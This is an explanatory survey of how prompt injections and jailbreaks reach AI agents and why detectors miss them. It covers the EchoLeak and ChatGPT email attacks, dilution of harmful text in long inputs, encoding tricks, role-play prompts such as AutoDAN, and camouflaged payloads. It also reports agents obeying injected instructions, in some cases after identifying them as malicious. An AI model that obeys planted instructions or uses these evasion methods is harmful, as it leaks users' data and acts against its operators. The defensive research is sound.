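# Detecting jailbreaks hidden in what AI agents read: long inputs, disguised instructions and recursive screening

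## What does an agent risk when it reads text from strangers?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as an email account or a file system, and reading what they return. Much of this is untrusted content, which neither the agent's user nor its operator wrote or checked. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, for instance by sending an email or editing a web page, can try to steer the agent by planting instructions there. Security researchers call such an instruction a prompt injection. To catch them, researchers build detectors, also called guardrails, which label an input malicious or safe before the agent acts on it.

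Attackers have two fairly simple ways to get past a detector that reads the input once and gives a single verdict. They can bury their instruction in a very long text, or word it to look like ordinary correspondence. One recent response is recursive screening, in which a language model cuts the text into pieces and has each piece checked. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) presents a detector built on this idea, called RLM-JB. Whether recursive screening helps depends partly on how an agent takes in text.

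### The agent loop

An agent works in rounds, which *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. At the start, the model's context window (the text it can take into account) holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's task. In each round, the model uses this context to choose one action. It either calls a tool with certain arguments or stops and writes its final answer. Ordinary software executes each tool call, which may change something outside the model, such as a file's location, and returns a result. The agent adds the call and the result to the context, and the next round starts from the longer text.

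In this design, everything the agent reads stays in its context. An instruction that arrives with the first tool result is still there when the model makes its fourth decision, so a single injection has several chances to work. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a user's email, bank account and similar services. In runs of four tool calls, injections that first appeared in round one succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for round two and 5.88% for round three. In runs of three calls, the gap between the first two rounds was much smaller, at 40.26% and 35.00%. Persistence probably explains only part of the difference, because an early injection also reaches the agent before it has made much progress on the user's task.

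### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose an AI office assistant has access to a company mailbox, and its user asks it to summarise a long email thread with a supplier and file the invoices. One message in the thread, from someone outside the company, contains an instruction to send the invoices to an outside address. When the assistant calls its email tool, the tool returns the whole thread, and the instruction enters the model's context window with everything else. The model then has to choose its next action with two instructions about the invoices in its context, one from the user and one from the outsider.

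An agent is supposed to follow the user's instructions over any it finds in the text it reads. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide the context into the system prompt, the user's message and the data, and rank these channels by authority, drawing on several AI companies' documents. The operator's system prompt ranks above the user's message, and tool results, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority, however official their wording. This ranking describes how developers want a model to behave, but no mechanism inside the model guarantees that it will.

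Databases can offer such a guarantee against a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text in a slot that the database engine never executes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between the user's request and the supplier's email. Developers can lower the odds of a mistake by training a model to favour instructions from the right channel, or by marking passages as data. David C advises assuming that some attacks will still succeed, and assessing the risk as if the attacker had direct access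 to the agent's tools. For the office assistant, that means assuming a stranger can read the company's invoices and send mail in its name.

An agent can follow an injected instruction even when its model's internal activations contain the information needed to detect it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The classifiers scored 0.934 to 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the same models still carried out the injected instructions.

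The invoice case is invented, but Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how an outsider could extract data by sending a single crafted email, with no click by the victim. The attack got past a Microsoft classifier built to catch such attempts. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Willison (2025) saw in it a familiar combination that he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The office assistant in the invoice case needs all three to do its job.

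It is harder to determine how often attackers try this. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. In October 2026, Sublime Security published an account of an invoice-fraud campaign that added prompt injection aimed at email agents. Both companies sell protection against such emails. Attackers also use hidden text for more modest purposes than taking over an agent. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*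 describes a phishing email padded with text from a harmless newsletter, apparently to get it past an AI-based mail filter.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input meant to make a model break its rules, typically by producing content that its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is a method in which an instruction in the text a model processes replaces or extends the task it was given. The injection is direct when it comes in the user's message, and indirect when it comes in content the agent fetches, as in the email thread.

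Damianakis and Psounis conclude that jailbreaks and injections overlap but that neither category contains the other. Someone who persuades a bare chatbot to give weapons instructions has jailbroken it, but this isn't an injection because there are no application instructions to override. The invoice message is only an injection, because people forward invoices every day and no safety training forbids it. An attacker can also combine the two. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps of an intrusion, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context and a jailbreak then unlocks actions the model would otherwise refuse.

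The distinction matters for defence because resistance to one attack does not carry over to the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that an agent that refuses every forbidden objective can still be vulnerable to direct injection, because it may follow a permitted objective that conflicts with its operator's instructions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) adds that jailbreaks and direct injections come from an authenticated user, whereas indirect injections do not. The invoice message is malicious because the supplier had no authority to make the request, so a detector that looks only for harmful requests can interpret the message correctly and still let it through.

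Researchers differ on whether a detector should separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates them and targets only injections that hijack an agent. Shavit treats them as one problem and labels all incoming text either malicious or safe. That is reasonable in practice, since an operator wants to block both, but it makes the test results easy to over-read. Shavit's threat model describes an agent that handles email and third-party documents, but the main tests use attacks in the style of AutoDAN, a method that searches automatically for jailbreak prompts. A further check used a public catalogue of injection texts, and Shavit leaves the evaluation of indirect prompt injection to future work. A high score on AutoDAN-style prompts is therefore good evidence that the detector catches jailbreaks, but rather weak evidence that it would catch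 the invoice message.

### What the attacker controls, and where a check can go

The usual threat model for indirect injection assumes that the attacker controls only some of the content the agent reads. An outsider can write anything in an email but can't change the user's task, the system prompt or the software that runs the tools. Wen et al. and Dong et al. both adopt versions of this assumption. It excludes some real attacks, such as those in which the attacker supplies the tool itself.

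Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which fields the agent will read and, in stronger variants, also the user's identity and the format of the tool calls. Such details may matter less than expected, since *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that inside information about the system or the victim helped the attacks of the time only marginally.

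A check can go in three places in the loop. The first is the incoming text, before the agent starts work. A mail gateway could scan each message on arrival, but it couldn't take into account the task the user will set later. The second is the tool result, between the email tool and the context window, where PromptArmor works. It uses a language model to check whether the returned data contains an injected instruction. If so, it removes that part and passes on the rest, so the assistant can still summarise the thread.

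The remaining place to check is the proposed action. A check there can notice that the assistant proposes to mail invoices to a stranger when the user asked for filing, without having to find the instruction in the thread. Wen and colleagues' system includes a checker of this kind. It receives the user's request, the record of earlier calls and the proposed call, but never the raw tool output, so the attacker's wording does not reach it directly. But if the outsider only wants the summary to leave out a disputed charge, there may be no suspicious action to stop.

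### Keeping score

Detectors make two kinds of error, and most of the standard metrics are ways of weighing them. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 emails, of which 50 carry an injection (the counts are invented for illustration):

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Safe emails | 19 false positives (FP) | 931 true negatives (TN) | 950 |

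- Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 45 / 50 = 90%. Some researchers report the false negative rate instead, which is 100% minus recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 19 / 950 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious: TP / (TP + FP) = 45 / 64, or about 70%.
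- F1 combines precision and recall in one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 79%.

Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how common attacks are, so a precision of 99% on a test set full of attacks does not carry over to a mailbox. At the rate in the web scan, one injection per 100,000 pages, a detector with the same 2% false positive rate would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every page that contained an injection.

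Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of attempts in which the attacker gets the behaviour he wants, divided by all attempts. It describes the whole system, so it can't be calculated from the table alone. If the operator blocks every flagged email and the agent obeys two of the five injections that the detector misses, the ASR is 2 / 50, or 4%. An agent often ignores an injection that its detector missed. In Shi and colleagues' tests, DataSentinel, a detector built for injections, missed 48.78% of the contaminated tool results, but attackers reached their goal in 38.63% of cases. A goal counted as reached if any one of four attack wordings worked, which favours the attackers.

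The tables in Shavit's RLM-JB paper use "ASR (Recall)" for the share of attacks that the detector caught, so the best figure, 98%, is a good result for the defender. In most other work on agents, ASR is the share of attacks that succeed, and 98% would mean that the defence had almost completely failed.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the ASR figures for agents come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated four environments, each with working tools and made-up data: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as transferring money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases (240 in the workspace, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking). The attacker's text sits where a third party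 could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

After each run, fixed code checks the state of the environment to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present, the share of attack cases in which it still solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the ASR. The first two are needed because an agent could avoid attacks sent by email by refusing to open any, but it would then fail tasks that require reading email.

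AgentDojo results are hard to interpret without knowing which model and attack were tested. In the 2024 paper, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate detector reduced that to 8%. Later studies measured higher rates without defenses. Wen and colleagues reported 30.66% with GPT-4o-mini, and Shi and colleagues reported 54.53% with GPT-4.1 under their any-of-four count. The benchmark has also grown, so percentages from different years may not cover the same cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of user task and attack.

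AgentDojo has a more basic limitation for testing attacks that rely on length, because its original tasks involve at most about 7,000 tokens of data, roughly 5,000 English words. A long supplier thread with its attachments can be many times longer, so a low ASR on AgentDojo is weak evidence that an agent would resist a malicious sentence that makes up a tiny share of such a thread.

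## Why does a long input hide a malicious instruction?

A detector that reads a long supplier thread in one pass can miss a malicious sentence in two ways. The first is truncation, where the detector's model accepts a limited amount of text and the software drops the rest, including the malicious sentence. The second is dilution, where the model processes every word but gives the malicious sentence too little weight. The detector misses the malicious part more often as that part becomes a smaller share of the input. A larger input limit solves truncation but may not reduce dilution.

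### Truncation

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta publishes for catching jailbreaks and injections, has a window of 512 tokens, or a little under 400 English words. In its *Prompt Guard* documentation, Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. If an operator skips that step and the software cuts the text at the limit, the classifier scans only the beginning.

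In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted instructions at random points in benchmark texts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Prompt Guard missed 84% to 99% of the instructions on five of the six datasets and 50% on the sixth, and raised no false alarms. Prompt Guard's 512-token window covers about 3% to 13% of a text that long, so truncation alone could produce most of these misses.

The harm truncation does depends on where the evidence is in the prompt. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied kNNGuard, a detector that compares each new prompt with 100 labelled examples. One half of the detector is a text encoder that ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. On harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the encoder still scored 0.811 and 0.758 in two test runs, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The harmful subject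 ran through the whole prompt, so almost any part of it was enough for detection.

Ronchetti's other task was to check an answer that came after a long source passage. Truncation removed the question and the answer from every input over 1,000 tokens, and the encoder did no better than guessing on those inputs. It also did no better than guessing on short inputs, so truncation was not its only problem. Detecting an injected sentence in an email is more like this task, because the sentence can be anywhere and the rest of the thread contains no sign of it.

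Detectors also miss injections in documents well within their length limit. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the detectors could read 512 tokens and the longest document with an injected instruction had 206, but they still passed some of these documents as safe. Such short texts also leave little room for dilution, so the wording of the instruction probably matters too.

### Measuring dilution

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured dilution directly by placing about 15,200 short samples from 17 safety benchmarks, each already labelled safe or harmful, in neutral text from English Wikipedia. To keep the filler neutral, the researchers discarded any passage that at least one of a set of guardrails flagged. They repeatedly doubled the total length, from 256 to 32,768 words, and put the sample at the start, the end or one of three points between. The correct label for each sample stayed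 the same throughout, since a harmful request is still harmful whatever text surrounds it.

They ran the resulting 30,400 inputs through 13 open guardrail models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of these have a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 configurations. Between the shortest and the longest inputs, recall on harmful samples fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of safe samples that the guardrails correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. The averages hide large differences between guardrails, as this selection of recall figures shows:

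| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |

Llama Guard 3 lost over 40% of its recall by the time inputs reached 1,024 words, about two pages. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model in the study, lost only 15 points over the whole range of input lengths. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, while the smaller PolyGuard kept much more of its recall.

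The average on safe samples stayed stable partly because most guardrails became more likely to call any input safe as the text grew, which improved their scores on safe samples in 11 of the 15 configurations. ShieldGemma ended up labelling every input safe, which gives a perfect score on safe content and zero recall on harmful content. The other four configurations got worse on safe samples, mainly because they began to produce answers that the test software couldn't parse. Chen and colleagues counted these answers as wrong whether the sample was safe or harmful. At 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's answers were unreadable, so its 0.1% score reflects both missed attacks and unreadable answers. An operator who blocks every input that gets an unreadable verdict would catch more attacks than that score suggests, but would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

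Guardrails also caught harmful samples more often at the start or end of the text than in the middle. For samples written as user prompts, the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. The topic of the filler had a smaller, perhaps unexpected effect. Recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the surrounding text was on a related subject. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text primes the guardrail to detect risk.

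The drop in recall is clearly not limited to filler from English Wikipedia articles, which are unlike the email in a mailbox. When part of the test was repeated on six guardrails with other filler, recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in real chat logs, from 83.7% to 49.0% in source code and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese text.

### Length or share?

In all of these tests, the harmful share of the text shrinks as the text gets longer, so either change could be responsible. Chen and colleagues separated the two by filling the whole text with copies of the harmful sample, which kept the harmful share at 100% as the input grew to 32,768 words.

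| Text around the harmful sample | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the sample | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Length without dilution therefore caused a drop of about 18 points, and length with dilution a drop of about 51, which is good evidence that dilution is the larger cause. The exact split is less certain because repetition gives the guardrail many chances to detect the same content. A model that missed most of the copies could still flag the text, so 18 points may understate the effect of length alone.

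A second comparison is consistent with the control. Guardrails caught 73.7% of harmful prompts when the harmful sample made up at least half of the words, and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

Part of the remaining loss may come from truncation, when a text exceeds a model's window. Another part may come from detectors built around short examples. Ronchetti found this in the other half of kNNGuard, which compares a language model's internal activations on the new prompt with its activations on the labelled examples. Those activations shift as a text gets longer, whatever its topic. With short examples, this half averaged 0.554 on harmful prompts over 1,000 tokens, which is close to guessing. It scored 0.722 when it compared long prompts with long examples.

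### From attention to verdict

The arithmetic of dilution is easiest to see in a detector that takes an average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of a larger model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request takes up k of the n tokens, its tokens score a on average, and the rest score b. The probe's output is then

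average = b + (k/n) × (a − b)

A 100-token request in a 200-token prompt moves the probe's output halfway from its score for the rest of the prompt to its score for the request. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request moves the output only one nine-thousandth of the way, far too little to cross a threshold. When Kramár and colleagues tested the probe on requests for help with cyberattacks, it missed 13.7% of them in short prompts and 99.1% in prompts close to a million tokens long.

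One fix is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. A probe that did this missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. Longer texts contain more harmless tokens, and a single high score among them can cause a false alarm. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found the same trade-off in a detector that scores short windows of text and keeps the highest score. At a fixed threshold, the detector's false positive rate reached 100% on 2,000-word documents. Its scores still ranked malicious documents above safe ones almost perfectly, so adjusting the threshold for length would have avoided most of those false alarms.

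Language-model guardrails combine information from the input in a way that falls between averaging and picking the maximum. They read the input, then give a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" as their next word. To produce that word, the model draws on earlier tokens in proportion to attention weights that add up to one, so each added sentence of filler can leave less weight for the malicious instruction.

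Chen and colleagues measured those weights in six guardrails. When the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, a factor of 128, the total weight on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The models therefore still gave the passage far more weight than an even spread would have, but not enough to keep the verdict the same.

The next step is the decision score. A language model assigns every possible next word a number called a logit, and the word with the highest logit wins. Chen and colleagues define the guardrail's margin as

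margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

where ℓ(unsafe) is the highest logit among the words that the guardrail uses for an unsafe verdict, and ℓ(safe) is the same for a safe one. A positive margin means that the guardrail flags the input. In all six guardrails the average margin on harmful samples shrank as the filler grew, and in several many samples dropped below zero. Because only the sign counts, a margin can shrink for a long time without any visible change. That may be why PolyGuard's recall fell by only 5 points up to 4,096 words and by another 37 after that.

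When copies of the sample filled the text, the attention weight on harmful content did not fall and the margins did not generally decline. When the filler was neutral, attention, margin and recall moved together even after Chen and colleagues controlled for length, with partial correlations of 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. Some other cause could explain all three, so the experiments that changed what the guardrail could attend to are more informative.

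In the first experiment, they took inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words and hid everything from the guardrails except the harmful passage and the guardrails' own standard template. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left the same number of tokens of filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains. The guardrails flagged that 24.0% without seeing the harmful passage, so some of their apparent successes on long inputs are probably false alarms on texts that happen to be harmful.

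In the second experiment, they picked the 5% of attention heads (the parallel units that compute the weights) that most consistently singled out the harmful passage, and increased those heads' attention to it. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. So these heads contribute to the verdict, but strengthening their attention recovered much less recall than removing the filler did.

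Chen and colleagues' main remedy is therefore to check the text in chunks, so that the harmful part makes up more of the chunk that contains it. This is better suited to an attack contained in a single passage than to a split payload, whose parts look harmless on their own.

### Injected instructions and larger detectors

LongGuard's samples are the harmful requests and answers that these guardrails are trained to recognise, not injected instructions like the invoice message. Chen and colleagues also did not test frontier models as detectors. Other studies address some of these gaps, but none has LongGuard's range of lengths and controls.

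*LongPIBench* (2026) has the closest test of how input length affects injected instructions, using an AI system that reviews research papers. It keeps the paper, the attack and the model the same and varies only how much of the paper the model receives: the abstract, the abstract with two sections, or the full text. Defences that worked on short inputs let more attacks succeed as the harmless text grew. *MINE* (2026) provides a larger paired test set of 694 injected samples, each with a short version and a long version, the latter averaging about 4,000 words.

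In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to LongGuard's filler removal, but with injected instructions. They used a language model's attention weights to find the three passages that had most influenced its answer, then gave only those passages to AttentionTracker, a detector that looks for attention shifting away from the user's instruction. AttentionTracker missed 64% of the plainest injections when given the full text, but 21% when given the three passages, and its false positive rate fell from 13% to 6%. This looks a lot like dilution, although the comparison counts only attacks that had worked on the model. The method also needs the model's answer before it can start.

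Long inputs can also make a detector flag harmless text. In Geng and colleagues' tests, AttentionTracker and DataSentinel caught every injection but also flagged every clean text, which makes them useless as filters. DataSentinel gives a model a small task with a known answer alongside the text, and flags the text if the model fails the task. A long harmless document can probably distract the model from its task just as an injection would. When Wang and colleagues gave DataSentinel only the three most influential passages, its false positive rate dropped from 100% to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of injections, depending on the attack.

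As for larger detectors, Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini 2.5 models, which are no longer current, to classify the same cyberattack requests:

| Detector | Missed in short prompts | Missed in prompts near a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |

The smallest model lost much of its recall but the two larger ones lost none, which is fairly strong evidence that dilution is avoidable when language models are used as detectors. The larger models' slight improvement means little, because the short and long sets contain different requests. The long test was also easier in one way, because the request was at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, whereas LongGuard's guardrails had the most trouble with the middle. The requests were also openly harmful, so the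 result doesn't show that Gemini would detect an ordinary-looking instruction about invoices.

### The agent's own model

The evidence suggests that dilution often hides an instruction from the defence without stopping the agent from following it. In LongPIBench's paper-review test, models without a defence were about as vulnerable with the full paper as with the abstract, but the added text made the defences less effective.

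Geng and colleagues measured how often models obeyed an instruction placed at random in their long texts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, obeyed in 27% to 97% of cases, depending on the task. GPT-5 obeyed in at most 1% of cases on four of the six tasks, but in 13% when answering questions about research papers and in 68% when completing code. The tests had no short version for comparison, so they can't show whether length made the models more likely to obey. But GPT-5, released in 2025, could still find and follow an instruction among thousands of tokens of other material, and its resistance on one task did not reliably predict its resistance on another.

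The agent and the detector may differ because a model attends more to an instruction when it is about to follow it. Geng and colleagues built their defence on this. They tell a small model to obey any instructions it finds in the text, then delete the words that receive the most attention as it begins to answer. This removed 90% of the injected tokens on average. A guardrail trained to look for harmful subjects may not attend as strongly to a polite request about invoices.

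Long inputs can weaken a model's refusals as well. Many-shot jailbreaking, published in 2024, does this by filling a prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless text can have a similar effect, and that a request's position in a long context affects whether the model refuses it.

Length accidentally protects some weak models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on web pages containing injections and found that small models often failed on long pages before they produced any usable output. The attack then failed too, which can make such a model look resistant. Small models flagged the injection in only 4.8% of cases, compared with 25.1% for closed-source models. In six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway. An operator who replaces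 a small model with one that handles long pages properly will lose the accidental protection and needs to test whether the new model resists injections.

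## How can a malicious instruction pass for ordinary text?

An attacker who can't hide an instruction in a long text can disguise the instruction itself. He can encode it, wrap a forbidden request in a story or role, or use semantic camouflage, which means wording an injected instruction so that it fits the document around it. Each disguise removes different evidence from a detector's view:

| Disguise | What it removes | What a detector can still find |
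|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Readable words | An odd-looking string |
| Story or role | A plainly stated harmful purpose | The forbidden subject, and often a familiar style of jailbreak |
| Semantic camouflage | Harmful subject matter, odd strings and the usual phrases of an injection | A conflict with the document's facts or the user's task |

### Encoded text

Encoding changes the characters of a message but leaves the message recoverable. Common forms include Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), simple ciphers, and invisible characters between the letters. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of encoded requests to a gap in safety training. The less a request resembles the examples in that training, the less reliably the model refuses it, even if the model can read it. Detectors trained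 on ordinary text have a similar gap.

In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts disguised with 19 encodings. When the encoding was a cipher, neither guardrail blocked more than 2 of the 100. A guardrail can fail because it can't read the prompt, or because it reads the prompt and passes it anyway. To distinguish these failures, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the guardrails' activations for plain prompts and applied it to the encoded ones. When the encoding put invisible characters between the letters, the classifier detected harmful content in 7 or 8 prompts in 100, depending on the guardrail, that the guardrail had judged safe. More safety training might fix those cases, but text that a guardrail can't read needs decoding first. For ciphers, the method couldn't determine which failure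 had occurred.

Several detectors therefore decode suspicious text before they classify it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) handles Base64, Zulu and the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places. It tries all 25 shifts and keeps the version that looks most like English. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) decodes Base64 because its classifier, which compares texts by meaning, otherwise places encoded prompts close to harmless ones. Shavit's RLM-JB also decodes text. All of these depend on recognising the encoding, so a prompt in an unfamiliar encoding may get through.

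A detector can also flag encoded text without decoding it. Language models represent common words as single tokens but break unfamiliar strings into short fragments, so encoded text has fewer characters per token. Using only the average number of characters per token, *Broken-Token* (2025) distinguished Base64 from ordinary text with 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the model's tokenizer. Some legitimate emails and files also contain encoded data, so a flagged string warrants a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

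Hiding text can also make an attack easier to detect. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes a detector for AI systems that screen job applications. It caught every payload with a known phrasing, but only 88.9% of reworded ones. The four it missed were all in plain, visible text. It caught the concealed ones because a hidden element or an invisible character is suspicious in a résumé whatever the words are. *ResumeShield* argues that attackers therefore face a dilemma, since a human reader would notice a visible instruction to the screening software. But a reader may not notice an instruction that is camouflaged as ordinary text.

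### Stories and roles

People who write jailbreaks by hand often ask a model to play a character with no rules, or present a forbidden request as part of a novel or a research project. The forbidden subject is still visible in the text, but the request appears to have a harmless purpose.

The first automatic methods for finding jailbreaks produced text that didn't look harmless. The best known, GCG, searched for a string of characters that made a model comply when added to a request, and it usually found gibberish. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a genetic search to find fluent prompts instead. It starts with variations on a handwritten role-play prompt, then repeatedly keeps and recombines the ones that bring the target model closest to complying. It works with whole sentences and word choices, so the results still read as English.

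This matters because a common check for gibberish relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. In tests against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, GCG's prompts had an average perplexity of 1,532 and AutoDAN's had 46. A filter that rejected high-perplexity prompts reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 39%, but AutoDAN's stayed at 98%.

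The filter failed because perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, not what the instructions are. A threshold strict enough to stop AutoDAN's prompts would probably also stop a lot of ordinary writing that contains names or technical terms. The models in that test are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but fluent text would get past a perplexity filter today for the same reason.

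Classifiers can still learn to recognise role-play jailbreaks from examples. In *Confidently Wrong*, three released classifiers missed only 1% to 14% of the role-play jailbreaks in a standard set. Two of the three did so partly by over-flagging, as they also flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in the set.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to detect the disguise itself. They treat a prompt as a goal, such as cheating in an online exam, combined with a framing, such as a film script. In their simplified account, a model complies when

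w(F) · (r − b) > U

where r and b are lists of the rewards and penalties of carrying out the goal, w(F) is the weight that the framing F puts on each of them, and U is a threshold learned in training. A new framing can therefore turn a refusal into compliance while the goal stays the same.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of prompts that shared a goal but differed in framing, or shared a framing but differed in goal. They used these to train a small network that splits a model's activations into two representations, one for the goal and one for the framing. Their detector, FrameShield, compares a new prompt's framing with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its framing is unusual enough. Across eight open models, the version of FrameShield that picks the most informative layer classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly. JBShield, an earlier detector that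 also uses activations, classified 59% to 75% correctly.

The framing and the goal are only partly separated. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing representation, and its goal explained 18%. FrameShield also relies on the disguise making the framing look unusual, but semantic camouflage is meant to make it look normal. The tests used jailbreak prompts, not instructions injected into documents.

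### Instructions that fit the document

Semantic camouflage suits injections like the invoice message, which contain nothing forbidden, so the outsider doesn't have to hide them in a story or a cipher. The outsider could describe sending the invoices to an external address as a routine part of the supplier's accounting, in the same tone as the rest of the thread.

A real attack on ChatGPT worked in a similar way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email from 2025 that looked like a follow-up about a company restructuring. It listed ordinary tasks for the recipient, and among them told the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside service, supposedly for compliance. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI reports that filters placed in front of an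 agent don't usually catch attacks this well developed, and compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The comparison fits the hardest cases, because the same sentence would be legitimate if the supplier really did want its invoices at that address.

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) measures how much camouflage reduces detection. The study has 45 tasks, split equally among finance, law and general questions, each with a document of 200 to 400 words. In every task, the attacker wants the model to reach a particular wrong conclusion, such as a recommendation to sell a stock. The obvious payloads use familiar phrases, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The camouflaged payloads have the same goal but use the document's own vocabulary and tone, for example in an analyst's comment on rising costs.

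The main detector was a language model whose prompt contained three obvious injections and two clean documents as examples. Pai ran it with Llama 3.1 8B and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and tested Llama Guard 3 for comparison:

| Detector | Obvious payloads flagged | Camouflaged payloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 0% |

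The drop appeared in all three fields for both language models. Neither model ever caught a camouflaged payload after missing the obvious version.

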